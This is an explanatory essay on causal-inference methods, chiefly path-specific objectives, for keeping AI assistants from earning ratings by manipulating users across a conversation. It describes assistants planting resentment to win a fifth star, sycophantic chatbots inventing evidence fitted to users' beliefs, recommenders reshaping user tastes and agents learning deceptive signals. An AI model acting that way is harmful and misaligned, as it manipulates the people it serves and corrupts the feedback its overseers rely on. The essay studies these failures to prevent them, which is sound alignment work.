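# Separating approved from manipulative influence in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants

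## The causal structure of a conversation

Developers train AI assistants partly on scores, such as a user's rating of a conversation or another model's prediction of that rating. An assistant can get a high score by doing useful work, or by writing something early on that changes what the user asks for and how they judge later answers. Training on the final score alone rewards both. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, has tools for separating these causal paths. One proposal that uses them, the path-specific objective, would credit an assistant only for effects that occur through paths its designers approve. To use it, designers first need to map what causes what in a conversation.

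A *turn* is one assistant message and the user reply that follows it. A *session* is one continuous conversation. Suppose a user starts a session by asking an assistant to tidy up a message to her sister about who will host a family holiday. The assistant returns a clean draft and adds that the sister seems to take her for granted. The user had never thought of it that way. She replies with three old grievances and asks whether she is right to be angry. The assistant says she is, and she asks for a second message cancelling the visit. The assistant writes it well, and she thanks it and gives the session five stars. If the first answer had contained only the draft, she would have sent it and given the session four stars.

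The user got the good writing she asked for, but she also came to resent her sister, which she had not requested. She thought the last message was worth five stars because of that resentment.

### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

In a causal graph, each point is a variable and each arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The arrows may not form a circle. A conversation fits this rule if every message has its own point. The user's first message affects the assistant's first reply, that reply affects the user's second message, and no message affects an earlier one. A graph with a single point for the user and another for the assistant would contain a circle, because each keeps reacting to the other.

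Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes three kinds of causal question, including association and intervention, with the example of a lawn sprinkler that runs half the time. The association between grass and sprinkler is that when the grass is healthy, the sprinkler is 90% likely to be on, written $P(\text{on} \mid \text{healthy}) = 0.9$. If someone intervenes by laying healthy turf, the sprinkler is still only 50% likely to be on, because grass has no effect on sprinklers. This is written $P(\text{on} \mid do(\text{healthy})) = 0.5$, where *do* marks the intervention. Turning the sprinkler on, however, does make healthy grass 90% likely.

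A counterfactual concerns a case that has already turned out one way. Suppose a lawn is healthy and nobody knows whether the sprinkler ran. Would the lawn have been healthy with the sprinkler on? Carey points out that experiments may not settle this. Suppose nine lawns in ten need water and the tenth is healthy only if it stays dry. Or suppose eight in ten need water, one is healthy whatever happens, and one dies whatever happens. In both situations, 90% of lawns are healthy if watered and 10% are healthy if not, so no experiment on the sprinkler can distinguish them. But the probability that the healthy lawn would have been healthy with the sprinkler on is 90% in the first situation and 100% in the second.

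Answering it requires a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and its own source of randomness. One can then hold the randomness fixed, change one variable and compute the others.

All three kinds of question arise for the user and her sister. Cutting remarks about relatives might be associated with higher ratings only because users who arrive angry both prompt such remarks and rate generously. A developer could intervene by making the assistant add or omit the remark at random, which would reveal its average effect on ratings. The rating this particular user would have given without the remark is a counterfactual. Separating the effects of different causal routes also requires counterfactuals, and these are demanding because they combine part of the world as it was with part as it would have been without the remark.

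### The graph, turn by turn

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, supply most of the notation. They write for political scientists who use chatbots in experiments, but the letters carry over. Assistant messages are $A_0, A_1, \ldots$ and user replies are $R_1, R_2, \ldots$, so that the whole conversation is

$$C = (A_0, R_1, A_1, R_2, \ldots, A_T).$$

The *history* $H_t = (A_0, R_1, \ldots, R_t)$ is everything that the two parties have written before message $A_t$. When the user speaks first, as in the example, the opening request goes into $H_0$. The assistant follows a *policy* $\pi = (\pi_0, \ldots, \pi_T)$, a rule that turns each history into a message or into a distribution over messages:

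$$A_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid H_t).$$

A developer sets the policy through the system prompt, the model's training and settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the wording is. $U$ stands for what the user brings to the conversation (preferences, beliefs, conversational habits), and $Y$ stands for an outcome that researchers measure afterward, in this case the score.

Fresh and Shin have no separate letter for the *user state*, meaning what the user believes, wants, feels and trusts at a given turn. Let $M_t$ be that state just after the user has read $A_t$. The graph then has these arrows:

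| Arrow | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $A_t \to M_t$ | Reading a message changes the user | The remark suggests that the sister is ungrateful |
| $M_t \to R_{t+1}$ | The user state shapes the reply | The user lists grievances |
| $H_t \to A_t$ | The assistant answers the whole history | It takes up the grievances and agrees |
| $R_{t+1} \to M_{t+1}$ | Writing a reply changes its writer | Having listed grievances, the user feels them more |
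| $M_t \to M_{t+1}$ | States last | The resentment is still there a turn later |
| $U \to M_t, R_t, Y$ | Traits matter throughout | Someone more easygoing would have ignored the remark |
| $M_T \to Y$ | The final state shapes the score | Five stars instead of four |

In a three-turn session, the longest causal path from the first message to the score passes through every variable in between: $A_0 \to M_0 \to R_1 \to A_1 \to M_1 \to R_2 \to A_2 \to M_2 \to Y$. Many paths are shorter, because $M_0$ also affects $M_1$ directly and $A_0$ remains in the history for every later message.

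When the user gives the score, every path to it in the graph runs through the user state, including the legitimate ones. Her anger and her recognition that the draft is well written are both states of mind. Designers therefore have to divide the user state itself, because checking whether a path passes through the user does not separate good influence from bad. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides states in a similar way for agents in general. It calls part of a state *delicate* when it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm, and it gives political beliefs as a possible example. It calls the rest *robust*. In the session about the sister, the user's feelings about her family are a plausible candidate for the delicate part, but her knowledge of what the draft contains is not. If an outside grader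 who read only the transcript gave the score instead, the graph would gain arrows from the messages straight to $Y$, but $M_t$ would still affect the grade through the replies.

### The two roles of the reply

The list of grievances, $R_1$, is a result of the assistant's first message, $A_0$, and part of what the assistant works from when it writes its second, $A_1$. We therefore treat $R_1$ as an outcome when we study the effect of $A_0$, but as part of the circumstances when we study the effect of $A_1$. This double role later makes it hard to separate paths by experiment.

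The second role is easy to see in practice. In the logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 36.3% of chatbot messages contained a reflective summary. The chatbots often rephrased and extended something the user had said, then added that it had grand implications. The users in these conversations had come to believe strange things, so the share may well be lower elsewhere.

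Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a simulation to test how much the feedback loop between user and chatbot matters. In each round, a user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, drawn at random according to how strongly she believes each side. The chatbot samples two pieces of evidence and reports one. She then revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. A comparison chatbot also invents evidence, but at random and regardless of her opinion, which removes the causal arrow from her reply to its next message.

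Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. Whenever the rate of sycophancy was above zero, the sycophantic chatbot brought users to 99% confidence in a falsehood significantly more often than the random one did at the same rate. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, users reached that confidence in half the conversations. Both chatbots could invent evidence, but only the sycophantic one fitted it to the user's reply. The simulated users reason perfectly and assume the chatbot is impartial, so these figures are not estimates of how often real people come to believe falsehoods. But the comparison does isolate the causal arrow from the user's reply to the chatbot's evidence, which cannot be done from transcripts alone.

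The analyst chooses which party counts as the one acting. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, 2024) uses a very similar two-step graph for people who write with a language model, but there the person's edits are the treatments and the model's suggestions are the responses, because the aim is to learn which ways of editing work. Judging an assistant's influence requires making the assistant's messages the treatments.

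A chatbot's policy does not fully determine the conversation, because the user writes half of it. Fresh and Shin imagine an experiment that assigns a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same deliberately uncivil chatbot. It opens the same way with both. The therapist soon steers the exchange towards civility, and a stranger reading the transcript would find little incivility. The troll answers with an insult, and the exchange escalates. An experimenter who compared the two transcripts and attributed any difference in later attitudes to incivility would partly be measuring existing differences between the two users. In the graph, $U$ affects the user's replies, which become part of the history that determines the next message, and $U$ also affects $Y$ directly.

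The therapist and the troll are invented, but simulations also suggest that users affect how a chatbot behaves. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one psychological vulnerability with one aim, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Concerning chatbot behaviour was most marked with simulated users prone to psychosis or mania and least marked with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It was less marked with psychologically healthy simulated users who had the same six aims. The model playing the users was also instructed to provoke failures, so some of the differences between profiles may reflect how much material each role gave it for doing so. Even so, the same chatbot behaved differently depending on who was writing to it, which is enough to justify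 the arrow.

### How users influence themselves

The arrow from $R_{t+1}$ to $M_{t+1}$ is the most likely to be left out because it does not involve the assistant. Fresh and Shin include it based on older work in psychology and economics. In self-signalling, people learn what they are like partly by observing what they do, so a user who has written three grievances has new evidence that she is a person with grievances. Research on cognitive consistency adds that people tend to adjust their beliefs to match what they have already said. Fresh and Shin do not measure either effect in conversations with AI systems. Chandra and colleagues omit the arrow from their model, in which the user revises her belief only in response to the chatbot's report, not her own statement.

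It matters because it lets the assistant influence the user's beliefs without making a claim. Suppose the first answer had ended with the question "Has she done this before?" instead of the remark about being taken for granted. The question asserts nothing, so a fact-checker would pass it. The user would still have written her list, and the list could still have influenced her beliefs. A designer who checked only the assistant's statements for bad influence would find none.

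### Choices in drawing the graph

Designers have to settle several matters before the graph is of use, and some of these choices decide what an analysis can find.

The assistant's next message may depend on every earlier word. Fresh and Shin therefore keep the full history rather than replace it with a short summary of everything relevant. They regard the existence of such a summary as a strong assumption, and observing it as even harder. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar assumption, since each variable in their graph depends only on the most recent step. A conversation fits that form if the "state" at each step includes the entire transcript and the user's mind, but such a state condenses very little.

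*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) gives some idea of what a summary would need to contain. In 30.1% of the conversations in a commercial collection, and in 48.7% of those in the research collection PRISM, no single user message contained more than half of the session's distinct content words. Among 187 commercial conversations with at least five user messages, the median share of the final vocabulary that had appeared rose from 24.5% after the first message to 86.8% after the fifth. Vocabulary is very different from belief or trust, but these figures rule out the simplest summary, which keeps only the latest message.

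We can observe the transcript but not $M_t$. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a project that trains models on simulated users, shows how much there is to track. Its template for a user state has a stable part (long-term goal, beliefs, values, background constraints, stance towards the assistant) and a changing part (short-term intent, emotion, unresolved tensions), along with the current level of trust and what raised or lowered it. All of this can be written down for a simulated user, but for a real user someone has to infer it from the replies.

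*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) reports that PUMA, a system that coaches people towards readiness to change, predicted the user's next motivational state with an accuracy of 0.613 in the first few turns and 0.757 after turn 10. The estimates are therefore worst at the start of a session, when a nudge can affect the most later turns. Paths through a state remain even when the state is unobserved. Farquhar and colleagues note that their method must then block the paths to both the observed and unobserved delicate parts of the state.

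Fresh and Shin measure the outcome once, after the conversation, and say that measuring a series of outcomes along the way would require adapting their framework. Farquhar and colleagues use a reward at every step and add the rewards together. Because the rewards are summed, scoring each turn does not by itself stop an early message from earning credit by raising later rewards. Counting only the current turn's reward does not rule out manipulation either, because flattery can raise that reward too.

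Who gives the scores may matter more than how many there are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the share of thumbs-up among users' thumbs ratings to study whether people prefer conversations with "disempowerment potential", roughly those that could leave users less able to judge or act for themselves. A thumbs-up is a natural measure of preference, but the conversation may have changed the person who gives it. The arrow $M_T \to Y$ in the graph represents this possibility.

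**Traits or states.** $U$ is fixed before the session begins, so no arrow runs from a message to $U$, and the model assumes that the assistant cannot influence anything placed there. Values and political outlook look like stable traits, but it seems safer to put only the user's outlook on arrival in $U$ and to put her outlook at each later turn in $M_t$, where an analysis can register a change. *Mind2Dialogue* lists beliefs and values under "stable state", and its template also has a line for accumulated shifts in them.

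### Control incentives

An assistant cannot avoid influencing the user in a conversation. A designer needs to know where that influence can raise the assistant's score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this gain as an instrumental control incentive, or *control incentive* for short.

Take any variable $X$, for instance the user's resentment, and a policy that is optimal for the score. Work out the expected score under that policy. Then work it out again with one change: $X$ takes the value it would have had if the assistant had sent some other message $a$, although the assistant still sends the message it chose. If the two results differ under every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a control incentive on $X$. In symbols,

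$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,Y_{X_a} \mid H_t\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,Y \mid H_t\,],$$

where $X_a$ is the value of $X$ under message $a$. Suppose that adding the remark about the sister is the only optimal choice and earns five stars. Leave the remark in, but give the user only as much resentment as she would have felt after the bare draft, which is none. She never asks to call off the visit and gives four stars. The scores differ, so there is a control incentive on her resentment.

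Computing those expectations for real users would be hard, but the graph alone can show whether a control incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a graph with a single decision, a control incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if a directed path, meaning one that follows the arrows forwards, leads from the decision through $X$ to the score. If there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. If there is one, some set of numbers compatible with the graph produces an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. The test also doesn't measure how strong the incentive is, and its result is reliable only if the arrows are correct.

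Their example is a system that picks posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making users easier to predict. The opinions users held beforehand also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to those earlier opinions, so they pass the test. The same is true of user traits $U$ in a conversation.

A *side effect* is a change that an agent has no reason to seek, given its objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) illustrates the difference between intended effects and side effects with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money, not to damage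 the car. A control incentive likewise covers only influence that helps an assistant achieve its objective, so an assistant with no incentive to change its user may still change her as a side effect.

The single-decision test needs some adjustment for a session because the assistant makes many decisions. Carey analyzes one decision at a time and treats the others as ordinary variables. If no path leads from a given message through $X$ to the score, that message has no control incentive on $X$, whatever policy governs the other decisions. If there is a path, the incentive can depend on those decisions. In Carey's example, a lock opens on 9-9, so choosing 9 as the second digit helps only if the first digit was 9. Similarly, telling a user she is right to be angry may benefit the assistant only because an earlier message made her angry. Farquhar and colleagues handle later decisions by assuming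 the agent will follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

When applied to the first message of the session about the sister, the test finds directed paths to the score through the user's resentment, her understanding of the draft, her trust in the assistant and each of her replies. The test identifies where influence could raise the score, but not whether that influence should be rewarded. For example, an assistant that asks a clarifying question has a control incentive on the answer, and nobody would want to remove that incentive.

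The score doesn't separate approved influence from manipulation either. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user watches anything that either suits her taste or is addictive. One policy always shows her what she likes, and another always shows her addictive content. Both earn the maximum score, and they differ only in the path by which the content leads her to watch. An assistant's messages affect its score through many more paths, so we need to decide which ones should earn it credit.

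## The path-specific objective and how it was tested

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective is designed to remove an agent's incentive to influence certain parts of a person, called the delicate state. It scores an action as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have under some default action. Designers therefore don't have to specify which changes in a person are good, as they would if they wrote a reward that encouraged good changes and penalized bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the objective removes the control incentive on the delicate state, and they test it in two small simulations.

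### Robust and delicate state

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts, changes the state of its environment and collects a reward at each step. Farquhar and colleagues split the state into a robust part, $S_t$, and a delicate part, $Z_t$. In a conversation, $Z_t$ would be the delicate part of the user state $M_t$, and $S_t$ would contain the rest of $M_t$ and the transcript.

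A state counts as delicate if it is *subtle* (hard to write a reward for) and *manipulable* (easy to harm on purpose). A state can be subtle for several reasons. It may be unethical to build any ranking of its possible values into a machine, as with political views. Designers may have a ranking in mind but doubt that they can describe it accurately. The state may be the mechanism that computes the reward, in which case an agent that alters it can also escape the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, since rewarding an agent for moving the price of an asset could amount to market manipulation. Or designers may want to keep roles separate, much as a judge may have to apply the law without regard to the political consequences. The user's resentment towards her sister seems subtle for the first two reasons.

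Leaving the delicate state out of the reward formula does not remove the incentive to influence it, because $Z$ and $S$ affect each other. A star rating has no term for resentment, but resentment led to the second message, which led to the fifth star.

The method also requires a third property, *stability*, which is not part of the definition of a delicate state. A state is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives random handling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. That reasoning looks weaker for a long private conversation, where most of the influence comes from one assistant.

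### Effects along chosen paths

The objective relies on nested counterfactuals, which Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects test results $T$ both directly and through attendance $A$. $A_l$ is the attendance there would be if the lecture were online, and $T_{A_l}$ is the test result there would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were $A_l$. No actual class is in this position, but comparing $T_{A_l}$ with the ordinary test result gives the effect of going online through attendance alone.

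The computer scientist Judea Pearl extended this idea in 2001 to any chosen set of paths. His method keeps only the arrows of the full causal graph $G$ along which the effect should travel, and calls the smaller graph $G'$. It then compares an action $a$ with a default action $\bar{a}$. Each variable still depends on all of its original causes, but it receives the value that results from $a$ if the arrow from a cause is in $G'$, and the value that the cause would have had under $\bar{a}$ if the arrow was deleted. The path-specific effect, written $SE_{G'}(a, \bar{a}; Y, \epsilon)$, is the difference that $a$ then makes to the outcome $Y$ relative to $\bar{a}$, with all the randomness in the model, $\epsilon$, kept the same in both cases.

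Farquhar and colleagues turn this measure of an effect into something to maximise. With $Y$ for the total score, the path-specific objective for one action is

$$Y^{G',\bar{a}}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar{a}; Y, \epsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar{a}}}.$$

The designer supplies the graph $G'$ and the default action $\bar{a}$. The policy $\pi$ determines all later actions, and $\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar{a}}$ is the causal model with those actions and the default in place. Because the policy determines the later actions, only one decision remains, and the graph test for control incentives applies.

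The paper's main proposition gives a simpler way to compute the objective. From the current step onwards, delete every arrow from an action to the delicate state and every arrow from the robust state to the delicate state. The objective is then equal, up to a constant, to

$$Y_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

This is the score when the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, while the delicate state takes the values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$ that it would have had under the default action. The constant is the expected score under the default. It is the same for every candidate action, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

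Suppose that in the session about the sister, the default is the bare draft and the delicate state is the user's resentment. Suppose also that a third option, a clearer draft with no remark, would earn an average of 4.5 stars.

| First message | Actual score | Score with resentment as after the bare draft | Credit relative to the bare draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare draft | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Draft with the remark | 5 | 4 | 0 |
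| Clearer draft | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

An assistant trained on the actual score would learn to add the remark. The path-specific objective gives no credit for the remark but still gives full credit for the better writing.

Deleting the arrows from the robust state blocks indirect influence on the delicate state. If the designer cut only the direct arrow from the message to the user's resentment, the remark could still prompt her to list her grievances in her reply, and writing the list would make her angrier. The arrows out of the delicate state stay in place, so an assistant can still notice that a user is grieving and choose its tone accordingly.

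Maximising the path-specific objective in the real environment is the same as maximising the ordinary score in the altered one, so the agent's incentives can be read from the altered graph, $G'$. This graph has no directed path from the action to the delicate state, so by the test of Everitt and colleagues the agent has no control incentive on that state. The agent's actions may still affect it as a side effect.

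To use the formula, designers need an estimate of $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$. The estimate must not depend on anything the current action affects, or the control incentive would return. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, or the usual guarantees that training converges would not hold. Experiments alone cannot identify these effects over more than one time step, so Farquhar and colleagues compute them in simulation.

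Several earlier proposals are special cases of the path-specific objective. Everitt and colleagues proposed learning a model of a user's preferences, freezing it and using the frozen copy to score recommendations, which amounts to holding the delicate state fixed. Another proposal, decoupled approval, gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it took, so that the action taken cannot corrupt the feedback about it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all such methods also need the protected state to be stable, which earlier work had not acknowledged.

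### Ignoring a change and preventing it

A designer could instead penalise the agent for changing the delicate state. Carey compares the two approaches. An impact penalty measures the distance $\delta$ between the delicate state and some baseline value $z'$, and subtracts a multiple of it from the score:

$$Y - \lambda\,\delta(Z, z').$$

This penalty adds an arrow from the delicate state to the objective, so the agent has a control incentive it may not have had before, which is to keep the state near the baseline. Suppose the baseline is how the user felt about her sister when the session began. If she starts to see the quarrel differently after thinking it over, an assistant with this penalty has a reason to talk her out of it. An assistant with the path-specific objective gains nothing whether her view changes or stays the same.

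The better approach depends on what the designers are worried about. Carey notes that people discover new interests while using a recommender, and that designers may welcome this as long as the system isn't manipulating them. A path-specific objective permits it. But if politically motivated creators are drawing users into extremism, the designers may want the system to resist, and an agent that is indifferent to the user's politics has no incentive to do so. The penalty would create that incentive. It can also be easier to estimate, because designers can define it by comparing the distribution of the delicate state under two policies, which they can measure with experiments. A path-specific objective requires knowing what the same user would have been like under the default.

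Carey uses a separate term, *impact incentive*, for the influence that a path-specific objective leaves in place. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a set distance from its value under a baseline policy. A graph allows an impact incentive whenever the agent's decision affects both the variable and the score, even through unconnected paths.

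### The barging example

In the first of the two simulations, which is very simple, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a small reward. The short path is quicker, but a person is standing on it, whom the agent can push into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
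| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues compute the path-specific agent's rewards as if the person were always on the path. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one and earns 1. They also calculate an "oracle" score, which deducts 11 for barging to reflect what the designers want. The standard agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1.

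Designers could have included that deduction in the reward from the start, and it would have worked in this environment because barging is a single, easily recognised action. The example is deliberately simpler than the cases the method is meant for, where nobody can specify the penalty.

In a second version, the path-specific agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. When it does, the person is already in the river, so the agent takes the short path and collects 10. Its average reward rises to 1.43, while its oracle score falls to 0.9. The difference between these figures implies that it barges about once in every twenty runs. An agent that always refused the short path would have a lower oracle score, because it would take the penalty for the accident without collecting the ice cream. Farquhar and colleagues consider it desirable in many cases for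 an agent to adapt to an accident in this way.

However, the objective doesn't account for the person's welfare. The agent won't push anyone into the river to reach the short path, but it will take the short path once someone has fallen in. If later rewards count in full, the agent also neither gains nor loses by barging, because barging and then taking the long path still scores 1 when the calculation keeps the person on the path.

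An assistant trained this way would behave similarly with a user who is already angry. It would have no incentive to make her angrier, but it could use her existing anger, for instance by writing a cancellation that an angry person would rate highly. If one of its earlier messages had accidentally made her angry, a later message could still get a higher rating as a result. How much of that gain counts toward the objective depends on whether the designers reset the baseline at each turn.

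### The recommendation experiment

The second simulation has users whose tastes can change. Farquhar and colleagues took it from 2020 work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike on systems that shift the population they serve. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws some users, with more loyal types appearing more often, and a small neural network picks an article type for each user. The probability of a click depends on the user's preferences. Each click earns a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Showing users an article type also makes them more interested in it, whether or not they click.

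The networks learn by gradient descent, adjusting their weights to predict clicks better. In addition, every 10 of the 2,000 steps, copies of the best-performing recommenders replace the worst. This selection favours recommenders whose earlier choices have made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, on the view that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good but should not try to change its users' tastes. They then used the path-specific objective to calculate the score for selection, in three versions:

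- With a fixed state, they scored recommenders as if users still had their original preferences.
- With a state baseline, they assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more preferred at every step.
- With a policy baseline, they simulated how preferences would have changed under a recommender that chose at random.

Across 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and loyalty changed at about the same rate, as the designers intended. None of the versions added more than 15% to training time, but the simulation already contains the rules for how preferences change. A developer would have to estimate those rules for real users.

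Farquhar and colleagues also tested context-swapping, a method from the earlier work that moves recommenders between groups of users so that none benefits from the changes it has caused. Context-swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

Users' tastes drifted under every method, even when recommendations were completely random. The simulated users become more interested in anything they see, so any recommender changes their tastes. A more accurate recommender also shows each user the same topics more often, which makes their tastes drift faster even if the system has no incentive to change them.

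This is an example of an unstable state, which the path-specific objective doesn't protect. The objective removed the additional drift that came from selecting for predictable users, but it couldn't remove the drift that came from giving people what they already liked. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not know what desirable behaviour towards user preferences would be, so the experiment has no oracle score for judging whether the remaining drift was harmful.

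### When approved and delicate effects occur together

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey and colleagues proposed an earlier version of the method, which chooses posts by predicting what users would click on if their opinions had not changed. Armstrong and Gorman raise a related objection to this version in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), arguing that such a prediction may be impossible to learn correctly.

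The paper's example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell them weapons. A new player loses to a skilled opponent who carries an expensive weapon, concludes that the weapon caused the loss, and buys one. The delicate state is the player's ranking of the weapons. The player also learns how to play from the match, which is a legitimate effect.

Suppose first that the opponent can carry either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that is no better but costs more. The player learns from either match that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword distorts the player's ranking. The method works here because a system that calculates purchases using the original ranking predicts a longsword sale either way, so it has no reason to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

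The method can fail if the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword. Watching a mace in use teaches the player how to use maces, so the knowledge and the distorted ranking always occur together. The system's data includes players who learned about swords and kept their original ranking, and players who learned about maces and came to overvalue them. It includes no players who learned about maces but kept their original ranking, yet the system has to predict what such a player would buy. Two explanations of mace sales fit this data. If the system attributes the sales to the distorted ranking, the method works as intended. If it attributes them to knowledge of maces, it predicts a mace sale even with the original ranking and keeps choosing the manipulative opponent.

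The ranking and the knowledge have *mutual information*, so each helps to predict the other. Armstrong and Gorman argue that this will generally favour whichever action was manipulative before, because its legitimate effects are also correlated with high sales. More data may include a few players with the missing combination, but they could be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on that artist.

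A commenter on the post also describes a case where the method works as intended. A recommender plans a sequence of five posts, and a user who doesn't click on one leaves the site. Each cat post has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes so keen on pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get an average of 2 clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts. If the recommender calculates with the user's original opinions, every panda post keeps its 40% chance and the expected total is only 0.66 clicks, so it chooses the cat posts. The same commenter notes that the method cannot prevent a change in the user's opinions if every available post would change them.

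In the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a co-author of *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* agreed that a variable without a control incentive isn't safe from influence, particularly if the variable and the score are statistically dependent. The concept was renamed "instrumental control incentive" to separate it from control as a side effect. A response argued that the danger is greater than this reply suggests, because an agent can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. In another comment, a reader proposes also holding the player's knowledge at its original value. That would close the gap, but each additional variable held fixed makes the agent less able to increase sales by any means.

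Farquhar and colleagues later treated the objection as a problem of stability. They imagine a case where the content that most interests a user, given her current worldview, would also radicalise her. A recommender would show it to her even if it had no incentive to radicalise her. They call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and leave them to future work.

This response deals with only part of the objection. In the radicalisation case, the system would still choose the harmful content even if the designers could calculate the objective perfectly, because the content gets its clicks through an approved path. In the mace case, a perfect calculation would remove the reason to choose the manipulative opponent, but the system cannot learn to make that calculation. Conversations can have both problems. A message that helps a user to explain what her sister did may also make her resent it.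 If the two effects nearly always occur together, a model trained on transcripts has little basis for determining which of them led the user to give a fifth star.

### Later work with communication and language models

Both of Farquhar and colleagues' tests predate today's conversational assistants, and neither involves language. Some later studies apply parts of the approach to language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the control-incentive test to design a training method for language-model agents. The method rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, and ignores what actually happens later. This removes the agent's incentive to set up higher rewards at later steps. *MONA* cuts paths according to when they reach the reward, whereas the path-specific objective cuts them according to which part of the state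 they pass through. An assistant trained with *MONA* could therefore still earn a high score by flattering the user within a single message, as the paper acknowledges.

*Resist and Update* (2026) identifies internal variables that determine a language model's answer, confidence and caveats, and moves them towards their counterfactual values, the ones they would have had if the user had applied no pressure. In three families of models, this made the model resist pressure while still responding to evidence. Like the path-specific method, it lets evidence through and blocks another kind of influence, but the influence it blocks is the user's influence on the model.

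Control incentives assume that an agent acts to maximise a known score, which may not hold for language models. Ward and colleagues infer the intentions of language models using a behavioural version of their test for intended effects, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that those intentions may be unclear. In its experiments, how deceptive a model was depended on what the recipient knew, the persona in the prompt and the stated objective, but the results did not establish that the model had a deceptive objective of its own. A model given a profit-maximising persona kept increasing concealment even when this worked against its stated goal. If a model has picked up manipulative habits for reasons unrelated to its score, removing the incentive from later training may not remove the habits.

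Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested the path-specific objective itself on communication, using two games that each had a single exchange and no language model. In the first, a signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Without the safeguard, it learns always to defend. When weak, it gives up 1 point by defending but gains 2 because the opponent takes it for strong. The path-specific objective removed the causal link from the signal to the opponent's decision during training. The signaller could then earn points only by doing what suited its type, so it learned to retreat when weak, which is the honest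 policy.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number and the other player has to guess it. The signaller usually earns points when the guess is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by causing a particular wrong guess. Removing the same arrow prevented deception here too. But all of the signaller's points depend on the other player's guess, so the signaller was left with no way to earn any and learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues did better with shielding, a method that checks each candidate policy for deception and adopts it only if it passes. In both games, shielding found the best honest policy. But their check runs through every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with a few signals but not in a conversation.

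An assistant whose users rate it is in much the same position as the signaller in the second game. Its score depends on how it affects what the user knows and thinks, so an objective that cut every path through the user would leave it with nothing to learn from.

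## Marking which influence on the user is approved

Before designers can compute a path-specific objective, they have to sort the assistant's effects on its user into approved and delicate ones. They can compute the objective even if they sort the effects badly.

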